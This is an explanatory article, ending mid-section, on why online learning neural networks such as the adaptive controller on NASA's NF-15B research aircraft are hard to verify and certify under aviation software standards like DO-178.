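# Online learning neural networks and why they resist conventional verification

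## How a neural network learns in operation, and what verification means

An online learning neural network is a computer program that keeps adjusting itself while it is in use. Engineers want such networks chiefly for machines that may change without warning. The best documented example is an F-15 fighter that NASA rebuilt to fly with simulated damage. These networks are hard to approve because aviation authorities examine a product before it enters service and then require it to stay as they examined it, but an online learning network can change as soon as it receives unfamiliar input.

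### Weights, errors and training

A neural network is a program that turns a set of input numbers into one or more output numbers. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the program. In the simplest design, the program multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and −1 give 1 − 3, or −2. Engineers usually set the weights by running a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure measures the error, which is the difference between the network's output and the output the engineers wanted, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps, often millions of times.

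Training usually stops before a neural network enters service. The network is then frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, so an operator who tests it on Monday knows that the same weights will be running on Friday. An online learning network continues to train in service, so its weights depend on its learning history, the ordered sequence of all the inputs and errors it has learned from. Two copies of one program, installed on the same day in two aircraft, can give different outputs for the same input after one aircraft has had a rough flight and the other a quiet one.

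Most neural networks that the public uses have frozen weights. A company trains a language model, releases it, and some months later releases a retrained successor under a new version number. What a user types changes the text the model works from, but usually not its weights. Some recommendation and advertising systems come closer to online learning, because their operators use recent clicks to update the weights at short intervals. In civil aviation, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified no adaptive flight control system for the national airspace.

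### Gain scheduling, and why anyone wants more

Aircraft already change their controllers in flight, but by a more cautious method than online learning. A flight controller compares what the aircraft is doing with what the pilot asked for, then multiplies the difference by a number called a gain to set how far the control surfaces move. A gain that suits slow flight is too large at high speed, where the same surface movement produces far more force, so one fixed set of gains does not work across the whole range of speeds and altitudes.

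To deal with this, designers who use gain scheduling build an ordinary controller, work out a separate set of gains for each of a finite number of speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and store the sets on board. In flight, the computer looks up the set that matches the current conditions. Jacklin counts this as partial adaptation and explains that certifiers can accept it because the controller is a classical, unchanging one at any one flight condition, and engineers can check each set by simulation and flight test at the condition they chose it for.

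The method needs a list of conditions. Speeds and altitudes are easy to list, and a fine enough grid of them covers practically anything the designers have thought of. Damage is much harder to list. For example, a hypothetical grid of ten speeds by ten altitudes requires 100 sets of gains. If one tail surface can jam at any of ten angles, the number rises to 1,000, and if a second surface can jam as well, it rises to 10,000, without counting a missing piece of wing. Jacklin says that specifying every upset, every degree of surface failure and every extent of damage would take infinite sets of conditions.

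An aircraft can also lose control without first being damaged. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes an aeroplane lost in 1984 after its wing-sweep angle changed without the accompanying transfer of fuel. The control system could not compensate for the change in stability, and the aircraft departed from controlled flight. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, at NASA, also point to uncrewed aircraft and long space missions, where sensors, bearings and valves wear out or break and nobody is there to replace them. Designers of a learning controller do not have to list such events in advance. They fix the controller's structure, and it adjusts its numerical parameters during operation, using the errors that the failure produces.

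### The F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project built a controller of this kind and flew it with a pilot on board. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B, tail number 837, based at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California. It had two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing, and no mechanical linkage between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, so every command passed through a computer. The learning controller described here, the project's second generation, first flew in early 2006.

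One of the failures the team simulated was a jammed stabilator. The stabilators are the movable tail surfaces that supply most of the F-15's power to pitch (nose up or down) and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that with one stabilator stuck, a pitch command yields half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. When the pilot pulls back on the stick, the nose rises sluggishly and one wing drops.

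The controller has a conventional part, which would fly the healthy aircraft perfectly well alone. When the pilot moves the stick, the signal goes to a reference model, a short formula for how a well-behaved aircraft ought to respond. For roll the formula is

p_ref / δ = K / (τs + 1)

where δ is the stick position, p_ref the roll rate that the aircraft should reach, K the roll rate per inch of stick, τ a time constant, and s the variable that engineers use in place of time for such equations. In plain terms, if the pilot holds the stick over, the desired roll rate climbs quickly at first and then levels off, covering about 63 per cent of the way in τ seconds. The pitch formula is of second order, which means that it also has a natural frequency and a damping, like a weight on a spring in oil. The designers picked the constants to give Level 1 flying qualities, the best grade in the military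 specification.

The next step is called dynamic inversion. The computer holds a simplified description of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, in which the accelerations ẋ are the sum of the effects of the present motion x (through the table of numbers A) and the control surfaces u (through B). The program solves this equation for the surface positions that would produce the desired acceleration. Because the description is only approximate, a compensator measures the gap between the reference model and the real aircraft and adds a correction based on the gap's size, running total and rate of change.

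All of that is fixed. A jammed stabilator makes table B wrong, a change in aerodynamics makes A wrong, and beyond a certain point the compensator cannot make up for the error. The design therefore adds three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw (the nose swinging left or right). Each produces one number, a correction to the angular acceleration that the conventional part has commanded on its axis. Yaw differs slightly because it has a classical controller without a reference model, as Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues described in 2006.

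These networks are very small, with one weight for each input. The roll network has six inputs, the pitch network seven and the yaw network ten, for a total of 23 weights. The pitch network's inputs are the pitch command, the pitch error and its running total, the roll and yaw commands, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a constant 1. The full design is called a "sigma-pi" network because it sums products of its inputs, but the team chose not to multiply inputs together, so each network computes a plain weighted sum, as in the example with 2 and 3 above. More inputs would let a network handle more kinds of damage, but would also slow its learning and increase the disturbance during learning.

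That simplicity makes the weights easy to interpret, which is unusual for a neural network. Bosworth notes that changing the weight on pitch error has the same effect as changing a gain in the conventional controller. The weight on angle of attack adds a new feedback path. The weights on roll and yaw commands let the pitch network counter unwanted coupling between axes, and the weight on the constant 1 re-trims the aircraft. The system therefore adjusts its own gains, much as gain scheduling does, but to values that no one stored or tested.

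The system also does this without diagnosing the fault, so nothing on board has to determine whether a stabilator has jammed, or which one. The project's own summary, *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, calls the method "direct adaptive" because the system works on the error itself, whatever caused it.

### The learning rule

The learning rule is the fixed formula by which the program changes the weights. For the IFCS it reads

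Ẇ = −G (U_err B_a + L |U_err| W)

Ẇ is the rate at which the weight W changes. The computer applies the rule 80 times a second, so at each step it multiplies Ẇ by 0.0125 seconds and adds the result to W.

U_err is the error signal for the axis, which combines the current gap between the reference model and the aircraft with the gap accumulated over time. B_a is the weight's input. Their product changes a weight fastest when both are large, on the reasoning that a large input during a large error is probably related to it. The minus sign is there because, in roll and pitch, the controller subtracts the network's output from the command. If the aircraft lags behind the reference model, the error is positive, the weight on a positive input goes negative, and subtracting the negative correction strengthens the command.

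The adaptation gain, G, sets the overall speed of learning. If it is too small, the network learns too slowly to help a pilot in trouble, but Burken and his co-authors warn that too large a value makes the weights spike and sometimes change sign before the network settles.

L controls the second term, which pulls the weight back towards zero to stop it from growing indefinitely. The vertical bars around U_err denote the size of the error, regardless of its sign. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004), a West Virginia University report to NASA, includes these bars in the term, and they matter a great deal.

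Suppose, with invented values, that G = 10, L = 0.5 and B_a = 1, the error stays at 0.2, and the weight W starts at 0. At the first step, the second term is zero because W is zero, so the weight changes by −10 × 0.2 × 0.0125 = −0.025. At the second step, the bracket equals 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.025) = 0.1975, so the weight changes by slightly less, reaching about −0.0497. After 80 steps, or one second, it is about −1.27. The changes keep shrinking as the weight approaches −2, where the two terms in the bracket cancel.

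That limit is −B_a/L, which does not depend on the size of the error. If the error is halved to 0.1, the weight still approaches −2, but more slowly, reaching about −0.79 after one second. A small error that persists can therefore move a weight as far as a large one. Without the second term, the weight would have no limit, and the original error of 0.2 would drive it to −2 after one second and −20 after ten.

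If the error is reversed to −0.2, the weight rises towards +2 with the bars in place, the opposite of the previous case. Without the bars, the second term changes sign along with the error and pushes the weight away from zero. The weight would then be 3.4 after one second and about 286 after five.

The example is unrealistic because it holds the error constant, whereas the correction is meant to shrink it. It also leaves out the effect of the dead zone, a band of small errors that the rule ignores. To set the bands, the team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with a healthy aircraft, recorded the errors, and set each threshold at 120 per cent of what they observed. Suppose the healthy errors reached 0.1, so that the threshold is 0.12, and each unit of correction reduces the error by 0.1. The error starts at 0.2 as before. When the weight reaches −0.8, after about two thirds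 of a second, the error has fallen to 0.12 and learning stops. The weight then stays at −0.8 instead of drifting back to zero, because the pull towards zero is also proportional to the error, which the rule now treats as zero.

The dead zones were meant to stop the networks from adapting to a healthy aircraft. This narrowed the role described in the project's earlier summary, written before the flights, in which the networks improved performance at all times, including in normal flight. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that steady adaptation to small errors can drive the gains to their limits. Each of the 23 inputs had its own dead zone, with the awkward side effect that some weights on an axis could grow while others on the same axis did not change.

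The team also put hard limits on the size of the weights so that the networks would have only restricted authority over the aircraft in early flights. These limits also guarded against a weakness in the choice of inputs. Some inputs to the roll and pitch networks were computed from the same tracking error that drives the learning. When the error changes sign, such an input usually does too, so their product keeps the same sign (0.2 × 0.2 and −0.2 × −0.2 are both 0.04). As the error swings back and forth, the weight on such an input keeps getting pushed in the same direction, whereas an ordinary weight gets pushed both ways. The networks also ran on a separate computer, four to five steps behind the flight computer, and this lag alone produced errors that learning could not remove. The weight grew, which raised the gain and made the aircraft oscillate, and the oscillation made the weight grow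 further. A later version of the controller dropped the signal responsible, after flights in which the networks had helped with some failures but made the aircraft harder to fly with others.

### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking that a system does what its specification says. For the IFCS, much of this work was ordinary. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how engineers ran the same inputs, with known correct outputs, through the graphical design program, the C code generated from the design, and the flight processor connected to a simulation of the aircraft's data lines. They compared the results, allowing a small tolerance because the data lines carry less precise numbers than the computers do. Such a check can establish that the learning rule on board is the one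 the designers wrote down, but not what weights the rule will produce during a given flight.

Validation means checking that the system and its specification meet the real need. Here, that means checking whether a pilot with a jammed stabilator is better off with the networks switched on. Jacklin uses the word more narrowly, for testing finished code against its requirements, but the most common failure he describes is a failure of validation in the broader sense. Developers prove that the software does exactly what they designed, then discover that they specified the wrong thing.

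Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its use. NASA never needed certification for routine civil operation of its F-15, a research aircraft, but an airline would need it for its planes.

All three assume that somebody can specify correct behaviour, predict it, and check it before the product goes into use. This assumption is so ordinary that engineers seldom have to state it. A gain-scheduled controller fits it well, and a frozen network fits at least part of it, because the system tested on the bench is the one that will fly.

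Online learning causes problems for each part of the premise, though not equally. Specification is hard because the network is meant to handle events that nobody has described. Jacklin writes that the requirements for adaptive controllers are often known only "notionally", and the standard measures for classical controllers do not capture them. Gupta and colleagues add that the final test is the pilot's judgement of how the aircraft handles, which is necessarily subjective. A specification can require the aircraft to follow its reference model again after a failure, but it is harder to define how soon it must do so and how rough the pilot's ride may be in the meantime.

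The learning rule is a short calculation, and anyone with the full learning history could work out every weight exactly. But no one can predict the weights this way before the flight, because the history depends on the failure, the weather, and the pilot, who reacts to the aircraft while the networks react to the pilot.

Testing every state of the network is infeasible, even for one this small. If each of the 23 weights could take only ten values, there would be 10²³ combinations, and a computer that tested a million of them a second would need about three billion years. Engineers can avoid this if they can prove something about all the combinations at once, or keep the network within bounds they have checked. They need some such assurance because a controller free to make rapid changes to save a damaged aircraft can also, Jacklin warns, make a healthy one unflyable if the software malfunctions.

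## What "adaptive", "autonomous" and "nondeterministic" mean for such a network

Writers on aviation safety often describe controllers like the F-15's as adaptive, autonomous and nondeterministic. "Adaptive" fits well, but "autonomous" fits only in a narrow sense. "Nondeterministic" is mostly wrong, although the people who use it usually have a real difficulty in mind. An engineer who thinks a program behaves randomly will try to remove the randomness, but an online learning network can remain unpredictable even when no randomness is left.

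### Adaptive

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback to reach a goal when the system or its surroundings change. The surroundings can be the weather, the structure of the aircraft, or the computer on which the program runs. The FAA sponsored the study, and researchers at NASA and the avionics manufacturer Honeywell carried it out.

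The most important words in the definition are "active feedback", which Wilkinson and colleagues divide into a loop of four steps. In the F-15, the computer measures the aircraft's motion (collect), compares the measurements with the reference model (analyse), applies the learning rule to set new weights (decide), and includes the networks' corrections in the command (act). It then measures the error again, so the effect of each change influences the next.

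A gain-scheduled controller only selects a stored set of gains, regardless of whether those gains are working. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore do not count gain scheduling as adaptive, whereas Jacklin calls it partial adaptation. They disagree only about the word, since they all accept that conventional methods can verify such a controller.

Wilkinson and colleagues use "partially adaptive" differently, for systems that change their behaviour only periodically during operation. They call a system fully adaptive if it changes continuously. A network that engineers train during development and then freeze is neither once it enters service. The F-15's networks are hard to classify. Their learning rule runs 80 times a second, which suggests they are fully adaptive, but because of the dead zones, a healthy aircraft might finish a whole flight with its weights unchanged. A certifier has more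 reason to care whether the weights can change at all after approval than which category the system fits.

A fixed controller has to work tolerably over the whole range of conditions its designers expect, so it is rarely the best controller for any one of them. An adaptive controller can tune itself to the aircraft as it is. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the learning may not settle soon enough to keep the aircraft safe, or may fit sensor noise instead of the aircraft's real motion. They also point out that engineers can predict a conventional system's performance, at least roughly, for any given configuration and conditions, but can do this for an adaptive system only if they also know its learning history.

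### Autonomous

*Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a US research agenda from the National Research Council, describes autonomy as the ability to run a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, much as a human does. The cycle comes from the theory of air combat. The report applies it both to whole missions and to a digital flight control system that repeats the cycle 30 times a second. This description is so broad that nearly any modern autopilot has some autonomy.

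The committee was more specific about how much a system depends on its operator. It criticised the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, for defining an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned one that "does not allow pilot intervention". Hardly anyone would build such an aircraft, since operators want to be able to intervene. The committee proposed replacing "allow" with "require", and added that an autonomous aircraft could have people on board.

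By this measure the F-15 controller has very little autonomy. The pilot decides where to go and how to manoeuvre, and the networks only alter how the control surfaces respond to the stick. But no human approves the changes to the weights, and no human could at 80 steps a second.

A network can also contribute to autonomy without being adaptive. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) examine a network that detects other aircraft in camera images in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a document by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of autonomous flight control software. They present the detector as a possible step towards more autonomous aircraft, but assume that nothing in the network changes during operation. In principle, an aircraft could fly without a pilot using only frozen networks, whereas the F-15 had a pilot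 even though 23 weights could change.

Because the network's weights change during operation, the system in use is no longer the one someone tested, whether or not it has a pilot.

The committee's comparison of advanced automation with advanced autonomy mixes these two kinds of independence. It lists 17 traits and estimates how often each kind of system has them. Replacing human decision makers is rare for automation and possible for autonomy. Learning from feedback happens sometimes in automation and usually in autonomy. Behaviour determined by experience "rather than by design" never occurs in automation and usually does in autonomy. Taken literally, that last entry would make the F-15's networks an example of advanced autonomy, although they make no decisions that a pilot would consider part of the job.

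The entry also draws too sharp a contrast between experience and design. The F-15's designers chose everything about the networks except the values of the weights, and they set limits on those too. However, the committee did not offer its list as a test. It wrote that there are "no absolutes" separating automatic from autonomous systems, so it preferred the phrase "increasingly autonomous".

### Nondeterministic

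A program is deterministic if its current state and input together determine its next state and output. The state of an online learning network includes its weights. Most learning rules, including the F-15's, are formulas with no random step. If an engineer restores the starting weights and feeds in the recorded inputs and errors in their original order, the program will go through the same sequence of weights again.

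A network with a single weight shows both why this is true and why it helps less than one might hope. Let x be the input, w the weight and wx the output. After each output the network receives a target d, the output it should have given, and changes its weight by the rule

w ← w + 0.5(d − wx)x

The term in brackets is the error. With x = 1, the rule moves the weight halfway to the target. If w starts at 0 and the target is 2, the error is 2, so the weight rises to 1. If the next target is −2, the error is −3, so the weight falls by 1.5 to −0.5.

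Suppose a second copy also starts from 0 but receives the examples in reverse order. The target of −2 takes its weight to −1, and then the target of 2, with an error of 3, raises it to 0.5. Given an input of 1, the first copy now outputs −0.5 and the second outputs +0.5. The outputs have opposite signs even though both copies ran the same code on the same two examples and nothing random happened.

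For x = 1 and a starting weight of 0, the weight after any number of steps is half the latest target, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. Order matters because recent examples have more influence. An engineer training a network that will be frozen can avoid this by looking for the weight that gives the smallest total squared error on both examples. That weight is 0 whichever example came first. More importantly, the engineer can examine the result before anyone uses it. An online learning network has to learn from each example as it arrives, and it uses the result immediately.

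In this example, the difference between the two copies soon disappears if both then receive the same data with x = 1. Each step halves the gap between their weights, so after ten steps a gap of 1 has shrunk to less than 0.001. But the gap shrinks only while the network is learning. If x is 0, the rule changes nothing, and a dead zone can have the same effect. Suppose the rule ignores errors between −1 and 1, inclusive. A network that receives a single target of 2 moves its weight to 1. If every later target is 0, the error is always −1, which the rule ignores, and the weight stays at 1 indefinitely. A second copy that never received the target of 2 stays at 0, so the two networks continue to disagree however long they receive these identical later targets. The F-15's controller had dead zones of this general kind, and its flight tests, covered in a later section, offer some evidence of dependence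 on history.

A small difference can also grow in larger networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained image-recognition networks with all randomness removed. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copy to a different solution. To check that the solutions differed, they measured the error along a straight line between the two networks' final weights and found that it rose between the endpoints. The error still rose after they reordered the second network's internal units to match the first, so the copy had probably not just learned the same solution in a different arrangement.

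This sensitivity faded quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same alterations just 0.5 per cent of the way through training, they had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large ones had any. Networks already trained on another task were also far less sensitive, though for some language tasks a longer period of earlier training made them more sensitive. An online learning network that starts from well-trained weights might therefore be fairly insensitive to small differences, but its designers would have to measure this. The result does not apply directly to the F-15's networks, which are plain weighted sums and, for a fixed set of data, have no separate solutions of this kind. But it shows that a fully deterministic process can be unpredictable to anyone who does not know its exact starting point.

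Ordinary controllers also have a memory. The F-15's conventional compensator keeps a running total of the error, so its output depends on the past. But engineers fixed its gains, so they can work out how it will react to a new error whatever the total is. A learned weight multiplies an input, so changing the weight changes how the network reacts to that input. In the single-weight example, one copy raises its output by half a unit for each extra unit of input, and the other lowers it by the same amount.

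Wilkinson and colleagues call the learned state "unobservable" and conclude that a tester will find it hard to say what output to expect. "Unobservable" seems too strong for a small network, since a computer can print out 23 weights at any moment. But the printout gives only the current weights, and a certifier needs to know about the weights on future flights.

### Where real randomness comes in

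Some learning systems are strictly nondeterministic, and all of them operate in conditions that never repeat exactly. Most of the usual causes of nondeterminism also affect ordinary software.

| Cause | What happens | Does it affect ordinary software? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise and turbulence | Measurements differ slightly between two otherwise identical flights | Yes |
| Thread timing | Parts of a program that run at the same time reach shared memory in a varying order | Yes |
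| Floating-point order | Rounding gives a different total when the computer adds the same numbers in a different order | Yes |
| Random starting weights | Two copies begin learning from different points | No |
| Exploration | The program tries actions at random to find out which work best | Only in the few programs that search at random |

The order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000, it rounds the result to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1001 after rounding. Real computers keep many more digits, but Cima and colleagues list the same effect among the difficulties of moving even a frozen network from the computer that trained it to the flight computer.

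Learning changes how long such disturbances last. A noisy reading spoils only one output in a simple fixed program, but in an online learning network it also shifts a weight, and the shift may remain. Variations in thread timing can have lasting effects too. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that a multithreaded program can still count as deterministic if its design handles timing properly, and that finishing the whole calculation before its deadline will probably be what matters. For a learning program, meeting the deadline is enough only if the order of the work cannot alter the result, because even a slightly different result becomes the starting point for the next step.

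Engineers can remove much of this randomness. They can store the starting weights, fix the order of the arithmetic, and leave out exploration, which the F-15's controller did not need because its reference model supplied the desired response. Measurement noise is an input rather than a property of the program, so a complete recording of the measurements makes the run repeatable. Nguyen (2018), of NASA's Ames Research Center, writes in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that designers can in theory make adaptive control deterministic, for example by avoiding neural networks and choosing the starting weights in advance, but that turbulence and other random processes bring the uncertainty back in practice. Determinism does not require avoiding neural networks, since a network with fixed starting weights and no random step is already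 deterministic. Avoiding them may still be good advice for other reasons, and Nguyen also recommends having as few adjustable parameters as possible.

Repeatability lets a team that finds a failure in the laboratory run the test again, get the same failure and look for its cause. It could also let accident investigators with a full recording reconstruct what the network had learned. But it doesn't let anyone predict before take-off which weights the next flight will produce.

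Wilkinson and colleagues began their project with objectives that contrasted adaptive systems with deterministic ones, as though no system could be both. They came to see the words "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" as a distraction, and after defining them, stopped using them for the rest of their discussion. They reasoned that every physical system contains some noise but can still be predictable if the noise makes no appreciable difference to its behaviour, and that an adaptive system may be deterministic or nondeterministic, depending on how it uses feedback. They decided that what matters for safety is whether people can understand, predict and verify the effects of adaptation, and they examined the objectives of DO-178B/C, the guidance for airborne software, on that basis.

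The National Research Council usually wrote the two terms together, as "adaptive/nondeterministic", even though it defined them separately. In its definitions, an adaptive system's response to given inputs varies over time because the system learns, while a nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs and may or may not be adaptive. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs, and not the weights, cannot tell the two apart, because in both cases the same input can give different outputs on different days. The council held that traditional verification, validation and certification suit neither, because those methods depend on a given input producing a predictable output. That is right, but the two problems have different remedies. A designer can remove a random step, but can make learning predictable only by restricting what the network may learn or by proving something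 about every course the learning could take.

### Is nondeterminism a red herring?

In a 2020 online discussion reported by Aviation Today, Luuk van Dijk, the founder and chief executive of Daedalean, called this concern "a bit of a red herring", arguing that engineers can fully reproduce and analyse what such a system does. He said developers have to show that the data used for training and testing represent the randomness of the real world well enough. His company wants regulators to approve its machine-learning products, so he had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but he also said that regulators should not simply step aside.

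His argument is sound for the systems his company was building. Daedalean was then partway through a joint project with EASA, to which van Dijk contributed, and that project assumed frozen networks. A frozen network is the same in flight as it was in testing, so if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will capture, the test error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in flight.

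When the network is learning, the claim about reproducibility still holds, provided someone records the whole learning history. The claim about representative data no longer holds in the same form, because a good score on a fair sample of inputs applies only to the weights at the time of the test, and learning may change them within a minute. The developer would need a fair sample of learning histories instead. If a sensor can give only ten different readings, a frozen network that responds to one reading at a time needs ten tests. With the same sensor, a network that learns 80 times a second could receive any of 10⁸⁰ sequences in its first second.

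Testers don't have to try them all. If a test covers a whole flight, from the starting weights to the landing, van Dijk's reasoning applies again, and the developer has to show that the sampled flights represent the real ones. But the flights that matter most involve damage that nobody has listed, so it is hard to know what a fair sample would be. Old recordings are also of limited use, because the network's corrections change how the aircraft moves, and so change the errors that the network learns from next. A recording made with one set of weights does not show what a network with other weights would have experienced. If the weights carry over from one flight to the next, the starting weights vary too. Resetting them before each take-off would keep the histories short, but would discard whatever the network had learned.

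## Where aviation software standards do not fit a program that keeps learning

Companies that develop airliner software normally follow DO-178, a document from RTCA (a private American association of aviation organisations) and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, was succeeded by DO-178C in December 2011. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide by the software-tools company AdaCore, describes most of the changes as clarifications. DO-178 is officially guidance, but Jacklin explains that developers generally treat it as a set of requirements because the FAA accepts other means of compliance without defining any. When he reviewed the document in 2008 to see where adaptive controllers would run into trouble, it made no special provision for them. Wilkinson and colleagues carried out a more detailed review for the same purpose in 2016.

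### How DO-178 works

The developer first assigns the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by causing the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover progressively milder effects, and Level E covers failures with no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives and require more checking by people who did not write the program. According to slides by Burken and colleagues, the F-15's four redundant flight control computers were at Level A, and the single computer that ran the learning algorithm was at Level B.

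Engineers then break the system requirements down into high-level software requirements, low-level requirements and finally code. Suppose one requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer must be able to trace that requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. A tutorial for the PHM Society (2010) lists this traceability among the main elements of DO-178B, along with reviews, requirements-based tests and coverage analysis. In a talk titled *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2006), a computer scientist at SRI International, described the aim as a program that performs "all and only the specified behaviors".

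Coverage analysis checks the tests themselves by recording which parts of the program they exercise. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. At Level B, every decision must also go both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the landing-gear warning, one test (low, gear up) runs every statement, and a second test, in which the warning stays silent, covers the decision. Level A needs three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

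### Six topics out of 25

Jacklin condensed DO-178B into a table of 25 topics and, using his own judgement, marked six as more difficult for adaptive systems than for conventional ones. The other 19, which include source code, problem reports and configuration records, take much the same work for both kinds of system. Nobody had taken an adaptive controller through certification, so he could not say whether his account of the gaps was complete.

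The first of the six is the definition of performance requirements. Engineers often specify a conventional controller by its gain margin, the factor by which they could multiply its gain before control became unstable. Suppose a controller removes a fraction g of the error at each step, leaving (1 − g) times the old error. If g exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the error grows. A controller with g = 0.5 therefore has a gain margin of 2/0.5, or 4, and meets a requirement of at least 2. If a learning rule later raises g to 1.6, the margin drops to 1.25 and the controller no longer meets the requirement.

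Jacklin writes that such margins have no meaning for a controller whose gains keep changing, but that engineers can still calculate them in simulation, one point at a time. A requirement to recover from unforeseen damage is harder to fix because it has no pass criterion. It leaves open how much of the wing may be missing and whether the aircraft must be level again in two seconds or in ten. Some damage would be too severe for any controller, so a crash in the simulator would not prove that the software had failed. Whoever writes the requirement must also decide whether the controller is always active or works only when the pilot enables it. Jacklin suggests that a controller enabled by the pilot might count as a pilot's aid and qualify for a lower safety category.

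A second topic is the software requirements, including derived requirements, which designers add during development. In the F-15, a reviewer could trace the learning rule to a requirement to apply that rule. But after a stabilator jams, the pitch network might learn a large weight on the roll command, so that moving the stick sideways also moves the nose up or down. No written requirement specifies that response, which would help the damaged aircraft but would be a fault in a healthy one running the same code. Derived requirements raise a similar problem. Even a seemingly minor one, such as a dead zone, can leave a weight at −0.8 after learning stops, and a safety assessor would need to know how that weight might affect the aircraft later in the flight.

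The verification plan has to explain how the developer will check that the network learns correctly and fast enough. Jacklin considers this the critical gap, because no reliable procedure existed and there may be no single correct set of weights to check against. In his example, two accelerometers on a wing measure the same motion, and the network can output the correct acceleration with any two weights that add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all give an output of 2 when both sensors read 2. If the second sensor then fails and reads 0, the outputs become 2, 1 and 6. Checking only the output during normal operation would miss this difference, but requiring particular weights would reject networks that work.

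Good control can also stop the learning early, because the weights barely change once the error is close to zero, even if they have not reached their mathematically correct values. Jacklin proposes testing the learning algorithm separately on artificial aircraft models with one known solution. This would catch a faulty algorithm, but he accepts that it would show only that the algorithm works under ideal or known conditions.

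DO-178B asks developers to define each test case's procedure and pass criteria before they write the code. A test case for an online learning network must specify the input and either the weights or the learning history that produced them. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that starting every run from identical conditions isn't feasible in service, because a pilot may switch the controller on, or the computer may restart, at any point in a flight.

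The same problem affects redundancy, a common safeguard. DO-178B advises some redundancy for critical software, preferably two programs that calculate the same answer by different methods. Jacklin warns that two learning programs could give different answers along the way even if both ended up controlling the aircraft well, so a difference would not show that either had failed.

Life cycle data are the records a developer keeps during the project. Control engineers often tune a design in simulation until it works and write down only the final version. Suppose a team tries learning rates of 5, 10 and 20, finds that 20 makes the simulated aircraft shake, and records only that it chose 10. A certifier could not tell how close the chosen rate was to one that causes shaking. Conventional projects also fail to record such results, but Jacklin thinks the problem is significantly worse for adaptive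 controllers because they are more complex.

The last topic is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the first plan listed in a Communications of the ACM article on DO-178B. In it, the applicant explains to the authority how it intends to comply. The developer of a new conventional autopilot can model this plan on earlier ones that the FAA accepted, but the developer of a learning controller has no accepted plan to copy. That developer also has to fill the plan with requirements, tests and records affected by the other five problems. Of the six topics, this one would probably become much easier after a first approval.

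### Why full coverage says almost nothing

In the landing-gear example, different behaviour comes from different paths through the program, so a record of the paths tested is informative. An online learning network can change its behaviour without taking a new path. The one-weight network in the previous section has no branches, so a single test runs every statement and gives full coverage, even by Level A's measure. A coverage tool would report 100 per cent for both copies described there, although one ended with a weight of −0.5 and the other with +0.5.

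The F-15's learning rule adds a few branches because the program ignores small errors and limits the size of each weight. A handful of tests could exercise these branches: one with an error small enough to be ignored, one with a larger error, and others that push a weight to its upper and lower limits. More tests cannot then raise the coverage score, although those already run may have tried only a few of the possible combinations of 23 weights.

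Ordinary controllers share some of this weakness. A line that multiplies an error by a gain runs identically whether the gain is right or wrong. But the gain is a fixed number in a document, so a reviewer can compare it with the design, whereas in a learning controller the number does not exist until the flight. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, an early NASA report on the F-15 project, Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002) similarly wrote that code verification concerns the network's software rather than its training, and that traditional tests of the code's internal structure may be adequate for it.

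Full coverage is still useful because it can reveal an untested branch or code that can never run, but it does not measure how much of the learned behaviour anyone has examined. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that certifiers need a comparable measure for the "learned state space", meaning all the values the weights could take, and that no such technique was known.

### Are the weights only data?

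Jacklin, citing a 2005 conference talk by V. Santhanam, reports that some developers think these worries are misplaced and that present methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin and colleagues accept one of Santhanam's points, that adaptive software can be deterministic.

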